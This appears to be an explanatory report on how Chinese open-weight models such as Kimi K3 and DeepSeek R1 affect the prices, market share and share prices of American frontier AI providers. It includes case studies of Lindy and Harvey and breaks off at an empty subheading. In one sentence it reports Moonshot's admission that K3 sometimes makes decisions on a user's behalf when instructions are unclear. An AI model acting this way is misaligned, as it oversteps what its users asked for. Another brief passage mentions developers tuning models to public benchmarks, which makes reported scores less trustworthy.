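# Open-weight AI models from abroad and the market position of US frontier providers

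## Open-weight models, frontier providers and the ways a company can use them

An open-weight model is an AI model that its developer has published for anyone to download and run. A closed model stays on machines that its developer controls or licenses, and customers can only pay for access. American companies sell the best-known closed models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, while most of the strongest open-weight models come from China. Since early 2025, these Chinese models have become good enough to do work that a business would otherwise buy from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Whether the American providers are losing customers, or will have to cut prices to keep them, depends on what an open-weight model offers a company and what it costs to switch.

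The weights, also called parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts until a model gives useful answers. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion of them and uses about 104 billion at a time, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). An open-source model comes with its training data and code as well as its weights, as Lambert explains in *Open Language Models* (2026). Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases for *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) and found that none met the usual definition of open source on training data. A buyer can still run and adapt such a model, but cannot check what data it was trained on.

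Companies usually adapt a model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on their own material, such as several thousand past support requests with staff-approved answers. A company that holds the weights also holds the fine-tuned version, but when a closed provider offers fine-tuning, that version stays with the provider.

Most businesses reach a model through an API, an interface that lets their software send it requests over the internet. The seller charges by the token, a piece of text a few characters long, and output tokens cost more than input tokens. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) listed Moonshot's price as $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, half the price of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. A job in which the model reads 200,000 tokens and writes 20,000 would cost $0.60 with Kimi and $1.20 with Opus if both models used the same number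 of tokens, which they rarely do. Closed models do not always cost more, since OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol cost the same per token as Kimi.

As of December 2026, the main sellers of closed models are Anthropic (the Claude models, including Fable and Opus), OpenAI (GPT) and Google (Gemini). The Chinese makers of open-weight models include Moonshot (Kimi), DeepSeek, Alibaba (Qwen), Z.ai (GLM), Xiaomi, MiniMax and Tencent. Mistral, in France, and several American companies also publish weights. Nvidia has its Nemotron models, Meta has Muse Spark Open, and Amazon released Ergo on 1 December. Some companies have offered both kinds of model. OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025, and Moonshot sold Kimi K3.1 Pro only as a service for twelve days before releasing the weights.

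China's lead among open models is recent. According to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025), many Chinese laboratories began by building on Llama, an open-weight model from Meta, before DeepSeek's R1 model drew worldwide attention in January 2025.

### Three ways to use a Chinese open-weight model

A company that chooses a Chinese model still has to decide where to run it, and that decision affects much of the argument about data and dependence.

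| Where the model runs | Who sees the data | Who receives the money | Who can withdraw the service |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own API | The Chinese developer | The developer | The developer |
| A third-party host in the user's country | The host | The host, which may owe the developer a share | The host; the developer has some hold over it through the licence |
| The company's own hardware (on-premise) | The company alone | Suppliers of hardware and power, and the company's own staff | Nobody from outside, though the licence and the law still apply |

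Using the developer's API takes the least effort but gives the customer the least control. In the terms of service for its developer platform, DeepSeek (2025) reserves the right to change, suspend or terminate services, and does not promise that they will stay available in any particular country. Chinese law governs the contract, a customer who sues must do so in Hangzhou, and DeepSeek limits its liability to what the customer spent in the previous twelve months. In its privacy policy, DeepSeek (2026) states that it collects, processes and stores personal data in China. That policy does not cover people who use another company's application built on the API. The company that runs the application is responsible to those users for what happens to their data.

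Providers also end services for ordinary commercial reasons. TrustList's software directory entry *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) cites a notice on Moonshot's pricing page that the company will retire its older K2 models from the API by the end of December 2026. Customers using those models through the API have to migrate, just as they would if OpenAI or Anthropic retired a model, but because the K2 weights are public, they can look for another provider to run them.

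That someone is usually a third-party host, though not every company that sells access to Kimi is one. *Kimi向微软、亚马逊、谷歌要30%分成，开源模型开始“海外收租”了*, from the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻), distinguishes hosts from resellers. A reseller passes the customer's request on to Moonshot or another company that runs the model, and earns the difference in price. A host loads the weights onto its own chips, does the engineering and sells tokens through its own API, so the request never has to reach Moonshot. Together AI, for example, serves Kimi K3 from infrastructure in the United States. A buyer who chose an American supplier to keep data out of China needs to know whether that supplier is a host or a reseller.

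More than ten companies offered Kimi K3, most of them at or slightly below Moonshot AI's own price. If one host drops the model or raises its price, a customer can move to another host and keep the same model, which a customer of a single-source model cannot do. However, Moonshot's licence for K3 requires any company that sells access to models to reach a separate agreement with Moonshot once the company and its affiliates take in more than $20 million in twelve months. In August 2026 Moonshot was asking Microsoft, Amazon and Google for up to 30 per cent of their revenue from K3, according to China Economic Review's *China’s Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over revenue sharing* (2026), which summarises a Reuters report. The talks were at an early stage, and the parties had not settled what usage data Moonshot would receive. Customers of hosted models can reasonably start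 by assuming that only the host sees their data, but they should confirm this in the contract.

On-premise deployment removes both outside parties. When Moonshot released Kimi K3, the newsletter Interconnected observed that anyone with enough computing power can run the model without dealing with its maker. The download is 1.56 terabytes, and the machines needed to run it are a large expense. No one else can switch off a copy that a company already holds, but the company has to find and fix faults itself because no one else is obliged to repair or update the model.

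### How far open models trail closed ones

None of this would matter commercially if open-weight models were much worse than closed ones. The difference is usually expressed as a delay. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used the Progress Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which puts models from different years on one scale. For each open-weight model, he found when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, stood at 337 points, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, stood at 323, which Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier. Claude Fable 5.2 led the index with 368.

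A delay of this kind grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model. Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind a month later. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind at its release, and Kimi K3 was 95. The figures leave out anything the closed laboratories have built but not released, so they describe only what a customer can buy.

Other measures give longer delays. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, compared open-weight and closed models on cybersecurity. The best open-weight model in mid-October 2026, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. That was before Moonshot released the K3.1 Pro weights. For general capability, Epoch AI had estimated an average delay of four months over the first part of 2026.

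The measured delay of open models depends at least as much on the choice of test as on the choice of subject. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares results on seventeen benchmarks and puts the delay at four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private questions. A likely reason is that developers can tune a model, on purpose or not, to tests they can see.

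The scores that Amazon (2026) published with Ergo fit that pattern. On DeepSWE, a public programming test, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 77.9, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 (71.3) and GPT-6 Astra (71.2). On a private programming test that Amazon drew from its own business, Kimi scored 58.6, against 85.3 for Opus and 80.8 for GPT-6 Astra. Ergo scored 65.4 on that test, but its lead over Kimi deserves some caution because Amazon wrote the test and built Ergo. The gap was wider on very long tasks, of which Claude Fable 5.2 completed 72.6 per cent, Ergo 20.5 and Kimi 13.1. Yet Kimi nearly matched Opus on GDPval-AA, a public test of professional work, scoring 89.0 against 90.8.

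A company can therefore learn little about its own case from a figure like "three months behind". The delay may not matter for drafting routine documents, but it may rule out the open model for a programming job that runs unattended for many hours.

### What "market position" means

Claims that Chinese models are taking the market from American providers can refer to share of use, normally counted in tokens, or share of spending, counted in dollars. They can also refer to the price a provider can charge before customers leave.

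A provider's share of use can differ from its share of spending. Suppose a company sends 80 per cent of its tokens to an open model at $1 per million and 20 per cent to a closed model at $10 per million. The closed provider then gets 20 per cent of the use but 71 per cent of the spending. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* found Chinese models in the top five places by tokens on the marketplace OpenRouter, but such a ranking cannot by itself show that American providers are losing income. A steady share of use does not show that income is steady either. A provider that halves its prices to retain its customers keeps its share of use but loses half its revenue on that use. In a fast-growing market, a provider's share of spending can also fall while its sales rise.

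### When switching pays

The case for moving to open models starts from the observation that most office work does not need the most capable model available. One investor told Axios that open models would eventually handle 95 per cent of business requests. Curt Meinhold, a technology executive whom Chan and O'Brien (2026), in *Meet the American techies*, interviewed, said that more than 90 per cent of users need only "something good enough". Both figures are guesses, but the reasoning behind them can be made exact. A buyer gains by moving *N* tasks to an open model when

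*N* × (closed cost − open cost − value lost to the weaker model) > switching cost

where the first three amounts in dollars are per task. The switching cost is what the company pays once to test the new model, rewrite its software and instructions, retrain staff and get approval.

Suppose a task costs $1.00 with a closed model and $0.30 with an open one, but the open model fails on two more tasks in every hundred and each failure costs $10 to fix. The extra failures add an average of $0.20 per task, so a company saves $0.50 on each task it moves to the open model. If switching costs $100,000, the company breaks even after 200,000 tasks. That takes two months at 100,000 tasks a month but more than three years at 5,000 a month, by which time the company will probably have changed models again.

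The result is very sensitive to the middle terms. If the extra failures cost $0.60 per task instead of $0.20, break-even rises to a million tasks, and at $0.70 or above the move never pays off at any volume. The closed provider can also eliminate the gain from moving by cutting its price to $0.50 per task. It would then keep the customer and all of the customer's tasks, but open models would still have weakened its position.

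The formula should also use the cost per completed task, which is total spending divided by the number of tasks done acceptably, rather than the seller's list prices. A model with cheap tokens may use more of them or need several attempts. Because the cost per completed task already includes repeated attempts, lost value should cover only the remaining harm, such as delays, staff time spent on corrections and unnoticed errors.

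A company can make this calculation separately for each kind of work, and few have a reason to move everything. Sorting, summarising and data extraction are done in high volume, and mistakes in them do little harm. The newsletter Interconnects predicts in *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) that open models will gain most in repetitive automation of this sort. As open models improve, a company also loses less by using one for any given task. Interconnects has also argued that the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible, which no open model can yet do well enough. On that view, frontier providers keep losing old work and gaining new work, and their income depends on which happens faster.

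The main reply to the switching argument is that customers buy a service, and the weights are only one part of it. Reliability, security, support and the software built around a model can keep a customer with a closed provider even when an open model does the task equally well at a lower price.

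## DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3: two releases and the market's reaction

The idea that customers buy a service, not just a set of weights, may also explain how investors reacted to two Chinese models. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, and Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) compares share price movements after the two releases. American indices fell by almost the same amount both times, but chip companies lost the most in 2025 and other Chinese AI laboratories lost the most in 2026. Taboga, who works at the Bank of Italy, concludes that open-weight models move profit between companies in the industry without eliminating it. Share prices reflect what investors expect companies to earn, so they are only indirect evidence about whether customers will leave.

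### What each model offered, and at what price

R1 is a reasoning model, so it works through intermediate steps in text before it answers. It has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion at a time. On mathematics and science tests, it roughly matched o1, OpenAI's reasoning model. DeepSeek charged $0.55 per million input tokens and $2.19 per million output tokens, while OpenAI charged $15 and $60 for o1-preview, about 27 times as much. Even GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model that R1 clearly beat on those tests, cost $2.50 and $10. Because anyone could download R1 and sell access to it, no seller could keep the price far above the cost of renting chips.

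DeepSeek also reported very low training costs. It said training R1's base model cost $5.576 million. A later peer-reviewed account put the computing for R1's reinforcement learning, a late stage of training that rewards good answers, at about $294,000. Stanford's AI Index had estimated training costs of $79 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and $170 million for the largest Llama 3.1 model. DeepSeek's base-model figure left out earlier research and trial runs, and analysts later doubted the company's claims. Investors still had reason to ask whether AI companies needed all the chips they planned to buy.

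Moonshot priced K3 much closer to its American rivals. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters and can take in about a million tokens at once. At launch it scored 57 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines tests of reasoning, programming and knowledge. According to Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026), only Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher. Moonshot AI's launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), acknowledged that K3 trailed both models overall and that users would notice the difference. The table lists the index scores with the prices, testing costs and speeds that Taboga collected.

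| Model | Index score | Input price per million tokens | Output price per million tokens | Cost of running the whole index | Output tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 57 | $3.00 | $15.00 | $2,437 | 33 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 | $5.00 | $30.00 | $3,443 | 69 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 56 | $5.00 | $25.00 | $3,753 | 58 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 60 | $10.00 | $50.00 | $5,631 | 73 |
| Grok 4.5 | 54 | $2.00 | $6.00 | $640 | 52 |
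| GLM-5.2 | 51 | $1.40 | $4.40 | $712 | 177 |

K3's list prices were 40 to 50 per cent below Sol's, but it cost only 29 per cent less to test because it used more tokens. K3 produced about 130 million output tokens during the tests, compared with a median of about 63 million for other models. At $15 per million, K3's output accounted for about $1,950 of its $2,437 bill. K3 was also the slowest model in the comparison, at less than half Sol's speed. Grok 4.5 and GLM-5.2, which scored a few points lower, cost less than a third as much to test.

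K3 had a smaller advantage, or none, on other measures. Artificial Analysis (2026) put the cost of an average task at $0.94 for K3 and $1.04 for Sol, a difference of 10 per cent. These are weighted averages, so they need not match the total bill. On AA-Briefcase, the firm's private test of long office projects that end in a spreadsheet or presentation, K3 cost $10.57 per task, more than Opus 4.8. It took 56 minutes on average, about two and a half times as long as Fable 5 (Artificial Analysis, *Kimi K3*, 2026). K3 did score well on the test, meeting 51 per cent of the grading criteria, compared with 41.8 per cent for Sol.

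OpenAI later lowered Sol's price to $4 and $20, and K3's remaining cost advantage disappeared. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3 vs GPT-5.6 Sol* puts the total cost of running a revised set of tests at $3,658 for K3 and $3,465 for Sol. Customers can also set Sol to reason for less time. At its second-highest setting, Sol matched K3's score at $1.18 per task, compared with $2.00 for K3. A company that had picked K3 for its token price would by then have been paying about 70 per cent more per task for the same score.

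### How share prices moved

Taboga measures each reaction between the closing prices on the first and last days of a window. The R1 window runs from Friday 24 to Monday 27 January 2025, because investors reacted only after adoption figures and outside analyses had circulated. The K3 window runs from Wednesday 15 to Friday 17 July 2026, so it covers two days of trading, compared with one for R1.

| | R1, 24–27 January 2025 | K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
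|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| SOX index of chip companies | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Amazon | +0.2% | −3.0% |
| Microsoft | −2.1% | −0.5% |
| OpenAI-linked futures | none traded | −5.0% |
| Anthropic-linked futures | none traded | −1.8% |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | not listed | −35.1% |
| MiniMax | not listed | −17.1% |
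| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| Tencent | +1.4% | −1.3% |
| Xiaomi | +0.7% | +3.9% |

Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in January 2025, as Mercer, Spillard and Martin noted in *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025). Taboga interprets the loss as a response to news about production costs. If a company could train and run a good model for a fraction of the usual cost, the industry had planned to buy too many chips.

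K3 came with no such claim. Its launch showed that another company could supply near-frontier models at near-frontier prices, which mattered most to companies selling similar models. Zhipu, which uses the name Z.ai abroad, had the highest-scoring open-weight model until K3 appeared. The timing also surprised people. *Markets may have just experienced their second DeepSeek shock* (Gordon, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was among those who had expected a Chinese model this strong to take another six months.

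Goldman Sachs gave a similar explanation for the losses at Zhipu and MiniMax. According to The Standard's *Moonshots Kimi K3 debut seen as AIs next DeepSeek Moment*, the bank thought investors were worried about volatile prices and how long any Chinese laboratory could stay ahead. Fear of a cheaper rival is a less likely cause, because K3's blended price was $2.30 per million tokens, compared with $0.90 for Zhipu's GLM-5.2.

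### How much the share prices can prove

The figures are raw returns, and Taboga makes no attempt to isolate the part that either model caused. An event study normally estimates how a share moves with the market in ordinary times and counts only the remainder:

abnormal return = actual return − return expected from the market's movement

A crude adjustment subtracts the change in the Nasdaq 100. By this measure, Nvidia did 14.0 percentage points worse than the index in 2025 but 1.5 points worse in 2026. In 2026 Alphabet did 3.4 points worse, and the Anthropic-linked futures did 1.3 points better. Nvidia's 2025 underperformance is so large that it would still appear under almost any adjustment. Most of the 2026 differences for American assets are too small to support a strong conclusion.

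Other news also moved prices that week. *Swings for AI stocks whipsaw markets worldwide, while oil prices keep climbing* (Choe, 2026) reported that chip shares had been under pressure for weeks because investors thought they had risen too far. The war with Iran had pushed oil from roughly $76 a barrel to almost $87 in a week, and Netflix fell 9.4 per cent after its results. The South Korean index, which two chip makers dominate, had already fallen 6.4 per cent on one day and 8.9 per cent on another.

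The daily figures also make K3 a doubtful explanation for the fall in chip shares. CommBank's *Wall Street falls as chip weakness offsets solid earnings* (2026) reports that they lost 4.3 per cent on Thursday 16 July. On Friday, after investors had had a night to study K3, the chip index lost a further 1.6 per cent, according to Briefing.com's *Stock Market Update*. Most of the two-day loss therefore came on Thursday, when K3 had been available for only hours.

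Friday's loss at Cadence, an American company that sells chip-design software, has a clearer link to K3. Its shares fell 9.5 per cent after Bloomberg reported that K3 had designed a working chip in 48 hours with free tools. Moonshot AI had presented the design as an early proof of concept and tested it only in simulation.

The Chinese losses were much larger, but the shares were unusually volatile. Zhipu's had risen more than 1,100 per cent by mid-July, and investors at times valued the company at over $127.6 billion (Fortune, 2026), about 1,200 times its revenue for the previous year. By 12 June, more than a month before K3, Zhipu had fallen 44.9 per cent from its peak and MiniMax 52.9 per cent, according to FT中文网's *From scarcity to execution*. Some of Zhipu's early investors could also sell from 8 July. Even so, The Star's *China’s Moonshot unveils AI model, fuelling tech rout* (2026)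 reports that Zhipu lost 28 per cent on the Friday, its biggest slide since listing. K3 probably caused a good part of that fall, though nobody can say how much.

The figures for OpenAI and Anthropic are the least reliable. Neither company had listed its shares, so Taboga used futures linked to the two companies that trade on cryptocurrency exchanges. These futures trade so little that a few orders can move the price, and the people placing them may not resemble ordinary shareholders. The two figures therefore do not establish whether investors expected K3 to hurt the American laboratories.

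### Whether open weights move profit or abolish it

Taboga explains the pattern of losses with what economists call complementary assets, the things a company needs besides its main technology in order to make money from it. For an AI provider they include:

- the software, tools and computing capacity that turn a model into a product
- customers who would find it costly to leave
- a range of models for different needs
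- contracts that a cautious buyer will accept
- private data for training

Moonshot gives away none of these when it publishes weights. A company that owns them can keep earning after its model loses its lead, but one that sells little besides a model risks losing revenue.

The software around a model matters a great deal. In a coding product such as Claude Code, a program called a harness selects the text to send the model, runs the commands the model produces and recovers from errors. Other parts of the service search for current information or keep enough chips running to answer quickly. Taboga argues that American providers increasingly sell this whole system and earn a better margin on it than on the model alone.

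However, rivals can copy or borrow some of it. Moonshot AI tested K3 inside Claude Code for several of its published scores, so Anthropic's harness evidently works with a competitor's model. SpaceXAI published the code of its own coding harness, Grok Build, in the week of the K3 launch, according to Axios. Third-party hosts supply the chips. Making the parts run together reliably remains hard to copy. Moonshot warned that K3's output can become unstable if a harness fails to pass back the model's earlier reasoning or if a user switches to K3 mid-session.

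Switching costs arise because a company has connected its AI tools to its own systems, set their permissions and written tests around one model's behaviour. As evidence, Taboga cites research on the marketplace OpenRouter, where closed models handled about 80 per cent of tokens in mid-2025 although they cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens and open models $0.23. This is weak evidence for switching costs, because changing models is unusually easy on OpenRouter. Customers who paid eight times as much there probably had other reasons, such as better results on hard tasks or habit. By July 2026 the closed models of the four leading American laboratories had only 23 per cent of the traffic. The two shares are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that customers' reasons for staying with closed models had weakened.

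The case for a range of models is stronger. A rival that matches one model does not displace the faster and cheaper ones in the range, and some customers prefer a particular style or need a model that handles speech or video. In the eight days up to K3's launch, American companies used cheaper models to undercut the Chinese ones. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 had been the cheapest model at its level, at $0.32 per task. According to Artificial Analysis, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna then matched its score at $0.21 and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 at $0.26. Zhipu was therefore losing its price advantage to American closed models just before Moonshot overtook it technically.

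Concerns about trust can favor either US frontier providers or open-weight models. Banks, hospitals and public bodies need a supplier that will sign a contract, document how it handles data and accept liability, and they get none of this by downloading a model. Moonshot also admits that K3 sometimes makes decisions on a user's behalf when instructions are unclear. But an American company hosting a Chinese model can sign the contract. Jeff Watkins, a consultant, argues in ITPro's *Big tech faces an adapt or die predicament* that open weights appeal to some regulated companies because they can decide where the data goes and when the model changes.

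Private data may be the least certain of the five advantages. Providers learn from their customers' corrections and complaints, and no competitor can buy that record. How long the advantage lasts depends on how much of it a competitor can recover by distillation, which Taboga leaves open.

The share prices of Zhipu and MiniMax fit the argument well, but others fit it less well. Alphabet has a search engine, a cloud business and billions of users, yet its shares fell 6.5 per cent, while the futures linked to Anthropic, which depends far more on its models, fell 1.8 per cent. Alibaba and Tencent had small losses, but both are investors in Moonshot and stood to gain from K3's success. Xiaomi, which Gordon does not list among Moonshot's backers, is better evidence that diversified companies are safe. The argument also risks being circular. If any company that survives must have had the right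 assets and any company that fails must have lacked them, no result could count against the argument. Testing it requires naming the vulnerable companies in advance.

Some of the profit may also leave the industry, because a customer who pays $0.30 for a task that used to cost $1.00 keeps the other $0.70. *Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value* (Zhao, 2025) found signs that investors expected this after DeepSeek's release. American companies with high exposure to generative AI earned abnormal returns 1.2 per cent higher than companies with low exposure. The effect was stronger among firms that were short of money or had confidential information to protect. These firms would gain most from a cheap model they could run themselves.

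The AI industry can make up for lower prices if sales volume grows enough. Taboga points out that the leading American laboratories' closed models processed nearly forty times as many tokens on OpenRouter in July 2026 as in January 2025, even as their share shrank. Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion to $82 billion in the year to April 2026, so the fear that had driven its shares down did not come true. Liu's *Another ‘DeepSeek moment’?* (2026) reports that analysts expected demand for computing to keep growing after K3 as well. These figures show that sales grew, but the argument depends on OpenAI and Anthropic having kept their profit margins, which the figures do not show.

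### The precedent of open-source software

Taboga supports the argument with the history of open-source software, which spread through business in the 1990s. Established vendors feared that free substitutes would wipe out their profits, but three decades later both kinds of software make money. Organisations with their own engineers took the free programs because they could inspect and change them. Others kept paying for a finished product with support. The vendors moved into services such as managed databases, security and consulting. Free web-server software also helped create the commercial internet, which brought new customers for other kinds of paid software.

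Some vendors eventually profited from the free programs. Microsoft, once openly hostile to the Linux operating system, now supports it on its cloud service, and Amazon sells access to open-source databases it does not own. OpenAI, Google and Nvidia may be trying something similar by publishing open-weight models while still selling closed models or chips.

Open-weight models differ from open-source software in who pays for the next version. Volunteers can repair and extend a program for years, but they could hardly pay to train a successor to K3. Companies publish open weights for commercial reasons and can stop, which would leave users with a model that falls further behind every month. Far fewer companies can use free weights than free software, because the weights cost more to run. Much open-source software works on an ordinary computer, whereas Moonshot AI recommends at least 64 specialised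 chips for K3. Ji and Pedone (2026), in *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*, quote an estimate of $4 million to $6 million for each rack of suitable Nvidia hardware.

Microsoft and Amazon did well from free software because they controlled the cloud services on which customers ran it. Vendors whose main product had a free substitute could lose heavily, as Taboga acknowledges. OpenAI and Anthropic rely on selling access to models much more than Microsoft, Amazon or Google do, so they could do badly even if the industry as a whole makes plenty of profit, as it did with free software. A repeat of that history might even favour the Chinese laboratories. Amanda Brock, the head of the British industry body OpenUK, told ITPro that China had studied how American companies became central to the industry by leading open projects, and had adopted an open-source strategy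 about eight years ago.

### What followed the launches

Moonshot ran short of computing capacity within days. On Sunday 19 July it stopped selling new Kimi subscriptions to individuals because requests over the previous 48 hours had nearly used up that capacity, according to Caixin's *Tech Brief (Jul. 20)* (2026). The company reserved its capacity for existing subscribers and promised to admit new ones gradually. It also split its subscription in two, with a separate plan for programming, to spread the load more evenly, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot pauses new Kimi K3 subscriptions after GPU demand maxes out*.

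Taboga takes the pause as direct evidence that a strong model without enough chips is an incomplete product. That is fair for Moonshot's own service, but the pause applied to consumer subscriptions (TechNode, 2026), so it does not show that Moonshot turned away businesses using its API. The pause also fell in the eleven days between K3's launch and the release of its weights on 27 July, when Moonshot was the only supplier of K3, just as a closed provider is of its own models. Once the weights were out, other companies could serve the model from their own machines, an advantage of openness that Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* pointed out at the time. The shortage therefore limited Moonshot's income from K3 more than the supply of K3 to American businesses.

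American laboratories released stronger models soon after K3, as they had after R1 in 2025. Mercer, Spillard and Martin recorded that OpenAI cut its prices twice and released a new reasoning model, o3-mini, within days of the reaction to R1. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on 24 July 2026, eight days after K3. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that it scored 61 on the Intelligence Index, four points above K3 and one above Fable 5. Google followed K3 with Gemini 3.6 Flash, a fast and efficient model.

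Taboga found no public evidence that American laboratories keep finished models in reserve for such occasions, as some commentators suspect. Eight days is far too short to develop a model like Opus 5, so K3 can at most have influenced when Anthropic released it and what it charged. The run of launches began before K3, with Grok 4.5 on 8 July and new models from OpenAI and Meta over the next two days.

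The price of Opus 5 may matter more than its score. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* lists the same token prices as for Opus 4.8, $5 for input and $25 for output, and promises performance close to Fable 5 at half the price. Anthropic had not cut the price of any existing model, but customers could now get nearly the best performance available for half of what it had cost in June.

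## Lindy and Harvey: replacing or supplementing Claude with a cheaper model

Lindy, a San Francisco company, makes an AI assistant that handles email, calendars and meeting preparation. It has more than two dozen employees, and its Anthropic bill had grown larger than its payroll, according to NPR's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* (2026). In June 2026 Flo Crivello, who runs Lindy, announced that the company had moved all its traffic to DeepSeek-V4, a Chinese model he called "10x cheaper". He said the switch had saved millions of dollars. Anthropic had already lost most of Lindy's traffic by the time it offered near-Fable performance at half the price.

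### What Lindy moved and how it tested the change

*Migrating from Claude to DeepSeek*, by Lindy engineer Škvorc (2026), describes a less complete move. It reports that Lindy moved most of its managed traffic from Google's Gemini and Anthropic's mid-priced Claude Sonnet to DeepSeek V4 Flash, the lighter version of V4, at the American host Atlas Cloud. Users can still select Sonnet, and Lindy keeps it for some harder work.

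Costs on the migrated routes fell by about 90 per cent, and Lindy did not need a near-frontier model to achieve this. The version of V4 Flash available in June scored 40 on the Intelligence Index (Artificial Analysis, 2026), while Claude Opus 4.8 scored 56 in July.

Lindy first replayed real tasks through several candidates, including GLM 5.1 and Kimi K2.6. The same model scored differently on different hosts. Škvorc suspects that some hosts had compressed the weights to save memory or had software faults. Buyers of open-weight models therefore have to test the model and the host together. Lindy's engineers then adjusted DeepSeek's instructions until its scores roughly matched the old set-up's.

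Kimi K2.5 had done well on replayed tasks, but when Lindy gave it to a small group of users, one complained that the assistant seemed to have had brain surgery overnight. Lindy therefore introduced DeepSeek gradually, starting with its own staff and a small share of customers. It scored the model's work on live requests and tracked whether people kept using the product, because disappointed users may leave without complaining.

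Evidence on quality after the switch is limited. The investor Tunguz quotes Lindy's announcement that performance had improved on "many core use cases", but Škvorc gives no figures for quality or retention. The migration took place in May and June, and his account is dated 9 June, so Lindy could have had only a few weeks of retention data, which Škvorc considers the minimum.

Other companies have reason to stay with American models. Jon Gordner, who runs the software start-up Comment.io, told NPR that a cheaper model was not worth two or three extra weeks of fixing its mistakes. He also pays less than the list price, because monthly subscriptions from Anthropic and OpenAI include tokens at a large discount. He expects the discount to end and would then start evaluating Chinese models.

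### Harvey's test on legal work

Harvey, which sells AI software to law firms, faces a harder version of Lindy's problem because a missed clause in a contract can be expensive. Its Legal Agent Benchmark contains 1,250 tasks from 24 practice areas. In one task, the model must read the contracts of a company for sale, find the clauses that a change of owner would trigger, and write a report for the lawyers on the deal.

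Experts have written more than 75,000 pass-or-fail criteria for these tasks, about 60 per task. Under the all-pass measure, a task counts only if the model meets all its criteria. Fireworks AI, which hosts and fine-tunes open models, ran 100 of the tasks as Harvey's research partner. It defends the strict measure by arguing that a report finding eight of ten risks "is not 80% useful, it is materially incomplete".

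The measure turns small differences in reliability into large differences in score. A model with a 91 per cent chance of meeting each criterion, independently of the others, would pass a 60-criterion task about 0.35 per cent of the time. Claude Opus 4.7 met 91 per cent of the criteria and passed 14 per cent of the tasks, so its misses must have been concentrated in some tasks.

Fireworks AI fine-tuned Kimi K2.6 on the model's own successful attempts at the benchmark. The last column below is the cost of each run divided by the number of tasks passed.

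| Set-up | Tasks fully passed, of 100 | Average share of criteria met | Cost of 100 tasks | Cost per fully passed task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 11 | 86.3% | $75 | $6.82 |
| Kimi K2.6, fine-tuned | 15 | 87.6% | $84 | $5.60 |
| GLM 5.1 | 12 | 89.2% | $121 | $10.08 |
| GPT-5.5 | 11 | 89.2% | $560 | $50.91 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14 | 91.1% | $954 | $68.14 |
| GLM 5.1 with Opus 4.7 as adviser | 18 | not reported | $368 | $20.44 |

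The fine-tuned Kimi's lead of one task over Opus is far too small to show that it is better. If the two results were independent samples, the standard error of the difference would be

√(0.15 × 0.85 / 100 + 0.14 × 0.86 / 100) ≈ 0.05

or five percentage points. The result is compatible with anything from Kimi being nine points worse to its being eleven points better. A task-by-task comparison could narrow that range, since both models attempted the same tasks. But even if Kimi had passed all of Opus's 14 tasks and one more, its lead would rest on a single task. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true one-point difference, a test would need about 19,500 tasks per model, more than fifteen times as many as the benchmark contains. Kimi's improvement from 11 to 15 could also be chance.

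The cost difference is much too large to be due to chance, though the amounts depend heavily on the set-up. Harvey's first report, *Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026), gave Opus 4.7 a pass rate of 7.1 per cent at about $50.90 per task, while Fireworks AI got 14 per cent at $9.54, although both used samples that mirrored the full benchmark's mix of tasks.

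A separate test supports the claim that an open model can match Opus for less. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026) compared models on 120 private tasks from Harvey, using its own software and a different AI judge. GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.8 each passed 7.5 per cent of the tasks, but GLM-5.2 cost about $1.30 per task and Opus 4.8 about $8.20. Claude Fable 5 passed 14.2 per cent at $18.90 per task, so a firm that wanted the best available work still had to pay Anthropic.

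### What the cost per passed task leaves out

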